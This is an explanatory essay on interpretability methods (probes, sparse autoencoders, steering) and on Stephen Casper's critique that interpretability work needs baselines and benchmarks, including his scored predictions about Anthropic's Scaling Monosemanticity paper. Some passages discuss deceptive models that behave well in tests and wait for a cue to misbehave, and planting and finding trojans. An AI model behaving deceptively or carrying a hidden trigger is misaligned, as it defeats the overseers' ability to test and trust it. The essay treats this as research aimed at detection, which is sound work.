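# Calls from within AI alignment for benchmarked, comparable evaluation of interpretability methods

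## What interpretability methods do, and what it means to test one

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with constants, called weights, that training adjusts until the outputs are right. People don't write the intermediate steps, so they have no description of them to start from. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations from its parts, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

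The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. A claim to understand a network in this sense can be tested, and could fail.

### Activations, neurons and circuits

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, usually sets negative totals to zero, and passes the new list on. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. Together they form a vector, x, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A neuron is a single entry in that vector. A language model computes one such vector at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one).

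Much interpretability research rests on the hope that directions in this space mean something. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which worked mainly on the image classifier InceptionV1, proposed that the basic units of a network are features, and that weights join features into circuits. It defined features as directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons and often just one neuron. Its best-developed example is a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The weights into these neurons from earlier, cruder curve detectors are positive along the path of the curve and small or negative around it, which shows how the network assembles a long curve from short tangents.

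Other neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons, which Olah and colleagues call polysemantic, make a network harder to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, there are 25 connections between meanings to tell apart. Olah and colleagues explain them by superposition, in which the network spreads a feature over several neurons that mainly represent other features. This lets the network represent more features than it has neurons, as long as the features that share neurons rarely occur together.

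### Finding what excites a neuron

The simplest way to guess what a neuron does is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate it most. These inputs are called dataset exemplars. A person, or nowadays a language model, looks for what they have in common and writes a label for the neuron.

Feature visualisation synthesises an input instead of searching for one. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the procedure for images: start from random noise, compute how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, shift every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. Written as a formula, the method looks for the image I that maximises

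a(I) − R(I)

where a(I) is the neuron's activation on the image and R(I) is a penalty on unnatural-looking images. Without some such constraint the procedure ends in a picture full of high-frequency noise, to which the network responds strongly and which it would never meet in practice. Researchers can also jitter and rotate the image between steps, or confine the search to pictures that a generative model can produce. The results then look far more realistic, but it becomes unclear how much of the picture came from the network under study.

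Exemplars don't separate what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it in the dataset. Optimised images get closer to the cause, but usually show only one extreme case. For one neuron, a single optimised image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, so it seemed reasonable to conclude that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimised several images to differ from one another and found that this label was wrong. Some of the new images had the texture of fur but no eyes. The exemplars were consistent with this, and included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog.

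A worse problem is that exemplars often suggest a tidy label even for a random direction in activation space, which nobody has any reason to think the network uses. *Feature Visualization* reports that this happens less often than with neurons. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that exemplars alone cannot identify the basic units of a network's computation.

### Linear probes

With a probe, the researcher picks the concept first and then looks for it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, puts the basic idea simply: train a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. A linear probe is the plainest version:

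p = σ(w·x + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here w holds one weight for each entry of the activation x. The product w·x multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, b is an offset, and the logistic function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the property is present. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects labeled requests, runs them through the model, stores x at some layer, and adjusts w and b, but not the model, until p matches the labels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

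In the image classifier ResNet-50, the error of their probes fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last, so the classes become easier to separate with depth. In their smaller experiment, on a network for handwritten digits, the early layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% before any training, when the weights were still random. A successful probe therefore shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that training put it there or that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

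### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what someone thought to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to avoid this limit and to undo superposition. An SAE is a small second network trained, without labels, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers try to match latents to concepts.

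Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the company Anthropic. Their design has two steps. An encoder decides how strongly each latent fires:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most latents stay off. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are on, with dᵢ as the dictionary direction of latent i and c as a constant vector:

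x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every latent that fires and is weighted by λ.

For example, suppose an activation has two entries, x = (3.4, 3.7), and the dictionary has three latents, one more than the number of dimensions. Let c be zero.

| Latent | Encoder weights eᵢ | Bias bᵢ | eᵢ·x + bᵢ | fᵢ(x) | Direction dᵢ |
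|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | −2 | −2.3 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −2 | −1.7 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only latent 3 fires, and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). This misses x by (0.4, −0.3), so the reconstruction error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.75. If latent 3 had the label "bridges", the SAE's description of this activation would be only "bridges, strength 5".

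A probe with w = (4, −3) and b = −1, applied to the same activation, computes 13.6 − 11.1 − 1 = 1.5. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.82, the property is probably present. Applied to the reconstruction (3, 4), the probe computes 12 − 12 − 1 = −1, and σ(−1) is only about 0.27, because the SAE left out a small part of the activation that the probe needed.

Real SAEs leave things out as well. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Sharkey and colleagues cite a harsher test of an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. When researchers substituted the SAE's reconstructions for the real activations,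 GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. At some layer the researcher replaces x with

x′ = x + αv

and the later layers carry on from there. The vector v sets the direction of the push and the number α its strength. One source for v is an SAE, which supplies the dictionary direction of a latent. Another is subtraction: the average activation on texts that show some behaviour, minus the average on texts that do not.

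In the toy case, v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5 move the activation to (6.4, 7.7). That doubles latent 3 from 5 to 10 and leaves the probe's reading at 0.82. A clumsier way to raise latent 3 to 10 is to set it inside the SAE and feed the decoded result, (6, 8), back into the model. This also discards the remainder (0.4, −0.3) and lowers the probe's reading to 0.27, so any change in the model's behaviour could come from either the larger latent or the lost remainder. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe an edit that avoids this problem by adding only the decoded change to the original activation. For a single latent, this is the same as the steering formula. Even then, they caution, the edited activation may be unlike anything the model produces by itself.

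### The missing ground truth

One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could directly check whether the model computes with the concept "Golden Gate Bridge" by comparing the dictionary with a list of the model's true concepts, but no one has such a list for a language model trained on ordinary text. When researchers generate artificial data, they can build a known dictionary into it and measure how much of that dictionary an SAE recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that for real language models, researchers have to validate each proposed interpretation some other way.

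Templeton and colleagues say they lack a "gold-standard" method for judging a dictionary, so they used the training loss as a stand-in. To check individual labels, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly a thousand activations of a latent against its label. For the four latents they chose, the strong activations fitted well, which is evidence that the labelled concept is present when the latent fires strongly. It was harder to measure whether a latent fires whenever its concept is present. Some of the field's larger ambitions depend on nothing being missing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an "ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features well enough to guarantee that the model will not deceive anyone, but it is hard to see how anyone would know that the list was complete.

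Part of the difficulty is that "this latent means X" can stand for different claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four: that an SAE recovers a structure someone specified beforehand, that a label predicts when its latent fires on fresh text, that the latent is a step in the computation by which the model reaches its answer, and that the latent is useful for some task. A latent labelled "positive sentiment" could sort film reviews accurately and work well for steering even if the model's own judgement of a review depends on quite different activations. Usefulness is attractive because researchers can measure it without first settling what the model's real concepts are.

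### Tasks, baselines and benchmarks

A downstream task is one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests or filtering junk mail. Suppose a company sells a junk mail filter that shows a diagram of its reasons for each verdict and catches 95 of every 100 junk messages, while a list of forty banned words catches 96. The word list is the baseline, the simpler or standard method for the same task. The comparison is fair only if both filters sorted the same messages and wrongly blocked about as many good ones, since a filter that blocks everything catches all the junk. If the comparison is fair, the diagrams may still be useful, but the filter's catch rate doesn't show that they are, because the word list does at least as well without them. A fixed set of labelled messages with a fixed score, on which anyone can test any filter, is a benchmark.

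An obvious baseline for an SAE that is supposed to detect harmful requests is a linear probe on the same activations. For steering, it is prompting the model to produce the behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues ranked fair comparisons with such baselines, on real tasks not chosen to favour the method, highest on their scale of evidence, and in 2025 they still found them relatively uncommon. By then, some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, had argued for some years that the usual evidence was too weak.

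Researchers already disagreed about standards in 2020, when Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability had no shared sense of how to evaluate its results. Some researchers wanted an "interpretability benchmark", and others wanted studies with human users. Olah and colleagues leaned towards the standards of natural science, where a claim about a small piece of a network becomes more credible by surviving attempts to refute it. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. They gave seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves, including a version with weights set by hand that largely reproduced the originals. They acknowledged that a drawback of this approach is that claims about circuits cover far less than the behaviour of a whole model.

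### Where the work appeared

*Zoom In* appeared in the online journal Distill as the first article in a series on circuits that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Distill told readers to treat the series as "early stage exploratory research". Researchers from the project later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and published on their own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where *Scaling Monosemanticity* also appeared. Many others posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on the AI Alignment Forum, its companion site for research.

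Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a short history of the field, report that until mid-2023 most mechanistic work circulated on online forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. It rarely reached academic venues, or even arXiv, where scientists post papers without waiting for review. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Much of the work therefore never went through conference review, where a referee might have asked for a baseline. Researchers in language processing had been arguing about probes and their controls for years, and Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Yonatan Belinkov's complaint in 2023 that one much-discussed paper had ignored about five years of work on its own topics, some of which had better baselines. Mechanistic researchers later began submitting to general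 machine-learning conferences, but much less to the specialist language-processing meetings where people like Belinkov would have reviewed their work.

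## The engineering critique from inside the alignment community

Belinkov's complaint came from outside the alignment community, but Stephen Casper, an MIT PhD student who works on interpretability for AI safety, made a longer version of it from inside. In February 2023 he began a series of twelve posts on the AI Alignment Forum. The first, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), states his thesis that interpretability research, in AI safety and elsewhere, is not very productive and may well stay that way. He admitted that he had worded this to provoke. But engineers working on real systems made little use of interpretability tools, even though a dataset of interpretability papers had by then reached 5,199 entries.

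The gap bothers Casper because he thinks interpretability matters. Engineers usually judge a model by its score on a test set. But a model can score well despite having learned a bias that the test set shares, or a behaviour that only rare inputs trigger. Interpretability tools might find such faults even when nobody knows beforehand what to look for. Casper argues that AI safety is fundamentally an engineering problem, so by now there should be more tools that help engineers.

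The posts built on *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey he had written with three others. It reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structures of neural networks and judged the state of the field "largely unproductive". A reader commenting on the forum announcement, *A survey on over 300 works about interpretability*, asked for the field's few greatest achievements, enough to fill a five-minute talk. A co-author replied that the answer was in a single paragraph on page ten.

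### Three grades of evidence

Räuker and colleagues rank evaluations from weak to strong. Casper sorts them into three grades, which he explains using the example of a neuron in an image classifier.

Suppose a researcher visualises a neuron and the image looks like dogs. If she announces without further testing that the neuron detects dogs, she is relying on intuition and reporting a hypothesis as a conclusion.

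Suppose she then runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to other things. This is a proper test because it could have failed, but Casper still counts it as weak. A neuron that correlates with dogs may be doing something much more complicated, and she hasn't yet used the label for anything.

Finally she removes the neuron. The network stops classifying dogs correctly but does as well as before on everything else. It also fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) dog pictures, which differ in kind from the data she had worked with. Casper is now satisfied, because she used the label to choose which part to remove to get a specific change, and she got it.

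A quantitative evaluation can still belong in the middle grade. Researchers often score a method on the same quantity they trained it to optimise, which is weak evidence unless that quantity is exactly what they care about. Others invent a new measure for each paper, so they can choose one that makes their technique look good. Casper includes his own work in this criticism, because he and his co-authors once used only proxy measures to compare ways of grouping neurons.

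Judging interpretability methods by intuition can also mislead researchers. Some have even proposed "persuadability" as a formal criterion, meaning how satisfying or comprehensible someone finds an explanation. Selecting for this favors methods that explain simple mechanisms well, because people grasp those easily, but Casper doubts that dangerous faults in advanced systems will be simple.

For the top grade he accepts three kinds of useful task:

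- Predicting how a system will behave on new inputs, especially OOD ones. Finding the trigger of a trojan, a behaviour that someone planted in the network, would count. So would designing an input that fools it.
- Controlling the system by edits, for example by removing a trojan cleanly.
- Replacing the system, or part of it, with something simpler that does the same nontrivial job, such as a decision tree or a short program.

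He argues that these cover the possibilities, since one can work with the inputs, work with the system, or get rid of the system. In each case he wants to know how the tool compares with other methods. By that standard even the last step of the dog example is unfinished, because nobody has checked whether an ordinary method, such as retraining on relabelled pictures, would remove the dogs just as cleanly.

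Räuker and colleagues wanted interpretability to have shared benchmarks like ImageNet, the dataset that drove a decade of progress in image classification. That progress came from many separate inventions that worked well together, and Räuker and colleagues expected interpretability to advance the same way, though most of its papers study one method at a time. They proposed planting flaws in networks and scoring interpretability methods by how well they help people find the flaws. Casper and others soon tried this.

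The critique drew on earlier work outside alignment. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton called the motives for interpretability "diverse and discordant", and in 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued for a more rigorous science of interpretability.

### Four papers from one conference

To avoid cherry-picking badly tested papers, Casper looked at every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference, that had "interpretability" in its title. He thought none of the four had a test that an engineer would find very compelling.

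Pan and colleagues sped up an image model by making it skip redundant patches of a picture, and offered the remaining patches as an explanation of which parts of the picture were important to its output. They wrote that their method was "obviously" better at picking out the parts of objects, but this was not obvious to Casper when he looked at the same pictures.

Ismail and colleagues trained networks to produce cleaner saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected the output. They measured how well the maps covered the features needed for classification, but this was close to what they had trained for, and they compared their results only with a random baseline. Earlier work had linked the same kind of training to resistance against adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network, but they did not use this resistance as a practical test.

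Kong and Chaudhuri studied which training examples most influence a generative model, using two small image datasets. One check was that each example has a high influence on itself, which Casper calls trivial. In another, the method flagged unusual images as anomalies only slightly more often than ordinary ones. Arenas and colleagues introduced a logical language for stating properties of models and measured how long it took to verify statements about decision trees. Casper acknowledges that their aim was theoretical.

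Four papers are far too few to estimate a rate, and a title search misses papers whose titles use a different word. The sample also has little to do with reverse-engineering circuits, an approach that was popular in AI safety and that Casper criticized separately.

### Alice, Bob and the single curve

*EIS II*, the second post, has a parable based on a 2015 incident in which users found that a Google image-recognition service often labelled black people as gorillas. Alice, a very skilled mechanistic researcher, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces. She publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. Another researcher edits the model as the hypothesis suggests, and it then classifies many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, sees that it contains strikingly few black people, and suggests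 retraining on more representative data. This mostly fixes the problem and has no side effects.

Casper concludes that different kinds of solution should be judged by the same standard. A method should get no extra credit for being difficult or for looking inside the network. Test scores and known biases in the data also provide valid insight into a model, and circuit diagrams should be compared with them on equal terms.

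The parable explains the rule but can't support it, because Casper chose the ending. As a commenter pointed out, Google actually stopped the software from labelling anything as a gorilla, and that was still the fix in 2018. Casper makes the point better with a thought experiment in a later post. He lists six things researchers had already done with other methods and asks how impressed readers would be to hear tomorrow that mechanistic researchers had done them with circuits. The six are repurposing an image generator, removing neurons responsible for biases, labelling the kinds of input on which networks tend to fail, greatly reducing a model's errors in a high-stakes setting, finding hundreds of ways to fool a classifier by pasting one picture into another, and rediscovering planted trojans.

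Another commenter thought the rule was too harsh on young technologies. The commenter's example was early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every way except their potential, and which people were right to judge leniently. This is a fair argument for patience and funding, but not for avoiding the comparison, because an engineer improving an electric car would want to know how far behind it was.

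A more serious objection is that mechanistic work may be the only way to catch a deceptive model, one that behaves well in every test and waits for a cue to misbehave. *EIS II* answers that AI can do immense harm without deception, and that other methods help against deception too. In a later interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Casper described mechanistic interpretability and latent adversarial training as uniquely equipped for the problem. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well even while an adversary disturbs its activations. So he gives mechanistic work a special role, but at least one other method shares that role, and researchers could compare the two.

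### The charges against mechanistic work

Casper argued that mechanistic research in AI safety cherry-picked its results, studied toy problems, did not scale and had not accomplished anything useful. He said that each paper he had in mind had at least one of these faults.

Casper used *Feature Visualization* as an example of cherry-picking. The article presents a single neuron and argues that its optimised images show cats, foxes and car bonnets, though Casper thought the bonnets looked more like pool tables. He considers this interpretation a great hypothesis, but the article confirms it with dataset exemplars, and he wondered why one shouldn't just use those. In a 2020 study by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted neurons' responses better with exemplars than with optimised images.

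A commenter defended feature visualisation by pointing to the article's section on neurons with similar exemplars, where the optimised images seem to show which specific aspect each neuron responds to. Casper accepted this, but replied that he had never heard anyone say feature visualisation was simply better than exemplars, only that people should use both. He still thought a test on a real task would have made a much stronger case. The defence relies on examples in which exemplars mislead, whereas Borowski and colleagues measured how well people did overall. Judging how much the optimised images add would require knowing how common the misleading cases are.

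Circuits offer even more room for selection, because a network contains so many groups of neurons. If a researcher can choose from 100,000 small groups, and one in a thousand looks meaningful by chance, she could publish a hundred convincing diagrams of groups that have no real meaning. Casper complains that Olah and colleagues picked out a number of circuits in *Zoom In* without correcting for how many they could have looked at. He also compared the cover images of *Feature Visualization* with random ones from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of visualisations, and found the random ones much harder to read. He admits that he puts his own best-looking examples in the first figure of his papers. But he worries that if a whole field does this, it will develop methods that work well in the best case, when safety depends on the average or worst case.

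Casper's criticism of toy tasks applies most strongly to a study of a real language model, GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the model sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. According to their explanation, the model collects the names, drops any that occur more than once, and outputs the remaining one, Mary. Casper tried a story in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wanted roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so this rule gives "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". The explanation may be right for the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, but it does not cover everything the model can do.

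Other well-known studies dealt with detecting curves, repeating whatever followed a word the last time it appeared, and addition in modular arithmetic. The papers gave no reason for choosing these tasks, so Casper suspected that some researchers had kept only the ones that worked. A person can also quickly write down a solution to each task, which makes it easy to guess what the network might be doing. People use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program, where researchers would not have this advantage. On the other hand, a wrong explanation is easier to catch when the task has a known solution.

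The third charge was about scale, since experts had produced these explanations by hand with enormous effort. Casper thinks the hard part is coming up with good hypotheses about mechanisms, and that researchers had avoided it by picking problems where the hypothesis was obvious. He wanted automated hypothesis generation to be the only mechanistic work the AI safety community prioritised. Räuker and colleagues ask for slightly less automation, with people screening interpretations rather than generating them. A commenter also found full automation too high a bar and proposed limiting how fast human labour grows with the size of the network. If it grew with the logarithm, for instance, going from a million parameters to a trillion would only double the work. Someone else replied that full automation would allow the fastest iteration, and that fast iteration matters more than almost anything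 else.

Casper's last criticism was that this work had produced nothing useful. He singled out Elhage and colleagues (2022), who claimed to have trained a more interpretable network. Their evidence was that people looking at exemplars found it easier to form hypotheses about its neurons than about those of a control network. Casper called this a textbook case of evaluation by intuition. That is a little unfair, since the experiment had a control and could have come out the other way. But it measured how easily people formed hypotheses and did not check whether the hypotheses were true. This matters because exemplars can suggest a tidy label even for a random direction.

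He was also wary of claims to have found the part of a network that performs a task. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) had shown that deleting the weights that don't help can get a network to do a task, without adjusting the rest. If pruning alone can create a working circuit, finding one inside a trained network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

### Concessions and replies

Despite his critical tone, Casper writes that all of these studies make fairly compelling cases for their hypotheses. He considers the work on curves and modular arithmetic thorough enough to leave little plausible doubt, and says Wang and colleagues ran good tests of the effect of removing their circuit. Apart from cherry-picking, his complaint is mostly about what researchers do with their explanations. He wishes they had gone on to debug a network or plant a backdoor.

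He also says that people should keep exploring, playing with toy models and trying out new concepts, as engineers do all the time. He objects only to such work taking up most of the effort. He gave Filan three reasons for pushing towards applications. Powerful AI may arrive soon, and people will need working tools when it does. The AI safety community leans so far towards basic science that a push the other way brings it closer to a sensible mix. And a benchmark or a real application shows whether the field is making progress, even if the signal is muddled. He added that people had been making the same case for basic understanding since about 2017, and that he had not seen any remarkable progress from it.

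The last of these reasons is the hardest to dismiss, as a comment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helps to show. Responding to Casper's first post, he listed possible explanations for why a research programme had not yet produced useful tools: it may have a clear plan but still lack some components, its researchers may only have a rough feeling that this sort of work must help, or they may be doing it because it is interesting, prestigious or paid. The first case would not worry him much, because people could check whether the work was on track. He thought the rough feeling was very common and could lead people to spend their effort badly.

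Casper asked for an example of a plan that someone had written out. Greenblatt suggested the Alignment Research Center, but said it hadn't published enough to make this clear. Another commenter suggested Anthropic's work on superposition. Superposition stops researchers from reading off circuits neuron by neuron, so on this view a useful tool has to wait until someone solves it. This example illustrates why early work can be valuable and still look useless. But a benchmark would help here too, because without one it would be hard to tell when superposition was solved well enough to continue with the plan.

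### Five tiers of rigour

In October 2024 Casper returned to the series and replaced his three grades with five tiers. He did not apply them to the dog neuron, but they fit it well enough:

| Tier | Casper's name | What it would take for the dog neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pontification | A researcher sees dogs in a picture and declares a dog detector |
| 2 | Basic science | The label correctly predicts responses to new photographs |
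| 3 | Streetlight or toy demonstration | Removing the neuron makes a small or conveniently chosen classifier forget dogs |
| 4 | Useful engineering | Removing it solves a real problem better than other machine-learning techniques do |
| 5 | Net safety benefit | The method lowers risk more than it helps people build more capable AI |

The old top grade is now split into two tiers, which differ in whether the work compares its method with others. Casper put several recent results near the top of the third tier. Marks and colleagues (2024) had found and reduced a known gender bias in a small language model without needing labels that distinguished the bias from the intended task. Casper liked that the method didn't need these labels, because people who debug a model often don't know exactly what they are looking for. He placed Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's demonstration of steering with the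 bridge latent, in the same tier. He found it impressive but would rather have seen Anthropic make the model unlearn something.

Casper thought that researchers had only just reached the fourth tier, with a study of the game-playing system AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from the network and taught them to skilled players, who found them useful. He considered it perhaps the most impressive interpretability research so far. But the study counts as fourth-tier work mainly because other methods might have struggled to do the same thing at all, which makes it an odd case for a rule about baselines.

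Nothing had reached the fifth tier, and a benchmark alone couldn't show that something had, because reaching it depends on who uses a tool and for what. Casper expected mechanistic methods to make it easier to remove abilities from a model than to add them, which favours safety, but he had little confidence that AI companies would use these methods only for good. After years of worrying that mechanistic interpretability would fail, he wondered if he should have worried more about what happens if it succeeds.

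### Other critics, and the field's own review

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie was more sceptical than Casper. In his 2023 post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he went through the ways in which interpretability of large models might reduce the risks from AI and rejected nearly all of them. He was most confident in rejecting "enumerative safety", the hope of listing a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. His example was a feature that looks like a gun, which might mean that the system is dangerous or just that it can recognise guns.

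Better benchmarks would not answer Segerie's critique, because a method could outperform all others on them and still have no part in a plan that works. One commenter objected that some of his points would count against any technique for building aligned models, and so were not reasons to prefer other technical work. Segerie replied that he did think most alignment work was less important than governance.

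In December 2023 Greenblatt, Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka published a dialogue that took up, among other things, how much of a model's performance an explanation has to recover. One way to measure this is to replace part of a model with what the explanation says it does, and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Suppose the model's average error is 3.0, rises to 5.0 when a researcher knocks the part out, and comes back down to 3.2 with the explanation in its place. The explanation has recovered

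(5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 90%

of the performance. This sounds high, but the last tenth may be most of what separates a large model from a much smaller one, as with the SAE on GPT-4 that cost the equivalent of nine-tenths of the training compute. The average also hides rare events. A model that misbehaves on one token in a million would have almost the same score if the explanation left the misbehaviour out.

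By 2025, much of Casper's position had become respectable. In a review published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September, Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as a separate step in reverse engineering, after splitting a network into components and describing what each one does. They discuss which models make hypotheses easier to check and how to validate methods with benchmarks. The fair comparisons they rank highest are close to Casper's fourth tier.

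Casper co-wrote the review, so it is not independent support for his views. But his co-authors came from a wide range of organizations, including Harvard, the evaluation group METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. One was Atticus Geiger. Casper had argued in *EIS V* that AI safety researchers were cutting themselves off from the wider field and reinventing its ideas, and a commenter had offered Geiger's work with Icard and Potts as a likely example of research the safety researchers had overlooked.

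## Predictions about laboratory papers, and how they scored

On 5 May 2024, when Anthropic was about to publish its next SAE paper, Casper listed ten things it might contain and gave each a probability. He had usually chosen which papers to criticize after reading them. Since a critic can always think of an experiment that a published paper lacks, a reader might suspect that he would have found fault with anything. The predictions partly address this suspicion because he made them before the paper came out.

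The paper was *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which came out on 21 May. Casper marked it the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). Someone later copied the full wording of his predictions into a forecasting question, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. In shortened form, with Casper's verdicts, they were:

| | What the paper would contain | Probability | Done? | Points |
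|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at the inputs that activate latents and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| 2 | Researchers turn hand-picked latents up or down while the model runs | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| 3 | A cherry-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| 4 | Fine-tuning the model through its SAE, with better results than standard cheap methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
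| 5 | "Passive scoping": with the SAE in place, the model does badly on OOD inputs | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data included | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| 7 | Finding and fixing a new fault that the SAE's training data did not include | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| 8 | Detecting anomalies without having seen examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| 9 | Latent adversarial training that disturbs the SAE's latents | 10% | No | −0.10 |
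| 10 | Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| | Total | 3.74 expected | 3 | −0.74 |

Casper expected the first three because researchers had already published similar work, but he thought none of them would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. For most of the rest, he named a baseline to beat. Fine-tuning through the SAE would have to beat methods like LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An SAE that detects anomalies by its high reconstruction error would have to beat an autoencoder without the sparsity penalty. For the arbitrary edits, he suggested that Anthropic take a random sample of edits from an earlier paper on model editing, so that nobody could select the ones that happened to work.

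Passive scoping means using an SAE to suppress abilities that are absent from its training data. For example, suppose a model gives bomb-making instructions only when someone tricks it, and the SAE's training data contain no such cases. The SAE may reconstruct the relevant activations so badly that the model loses the ability while the SAE is in place. This would be useful even if nobody knew what a single latent meant. Casper pointed out that neither this nor item 4 would really be interpretability. His list was a test of SAEs as tools, and an SAE could do well on parts of it without explaining anything.

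### What a score of −0.74 means

Under Casper's rule, a paper earns 1 − p points for each thing it does that he had given probability p, and loses p points for each thing it doesn't do. The probabilities get subtracted either way, so the total is just the number of things done minus the sum of the probabilities:

score = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

The first three items earned a total of 0.26 points. The probabilities for the other seven summed to 1, so Casper expected one of them to happen on average, but none did.

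The score therefore measures how far a paper fell short of one person's expectations. If Casper had given the last seven items no chance, the same paper would have scored +0.26. One commenter compared the result to a profitable company whose share price falls because investors had hoped for more. Casper said the paper was full of "brilliant experiments" but had still underperformed.

He forecast well, since everything he put above 50% happened and nothing he put below 50% did. His ten predictions have a Brier score of about 0.02. This common measure of forecast accuracy is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

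The shortfall is weak evidence, though. If the ten events were independent, Casper's probabilities would imply about a one-in-three chance that Anthropic did none of the last seven, and the total would typically fall about one point above or below the expected 3.74. The events aren't independent, which is why Casper later called the measure arguably flawed. A team that can beat fine-tuning at one job can probably beat it at others, so successes would tend to occur together. This doesn't change the expected total, but it makes getting none of the seven even less surprising.

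Whether the score is positive or negative also depends on one of Casper's verdicts. In May, he worded item 6 as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, and remarked that this would have to compete with screening the training data to be useful. When he marked the paper, he treated that condition as part of the prediction. Someone who read the item more loosely and counted Anthropic's steering experiments would add a full point, making the score +0.26. Casper's reading fits the purpose of his list, but a forecast meant to settle an argument should specify such details beforehand.

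### Whether Anthropic oversold the work

Casper then accused Anthropic of overselling. For example, he called the sentence "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" a motte-and-bailey claim, meaning one with a bold reading that people remember and a modest reading that its authors can defend. The modest reading is that some latents have sensible labels, while the bold one is that SAEs turn a large model into parts that people can understand. He also complained that the paper left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, such as Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), and that Anthropic's papers did not go through peer review.

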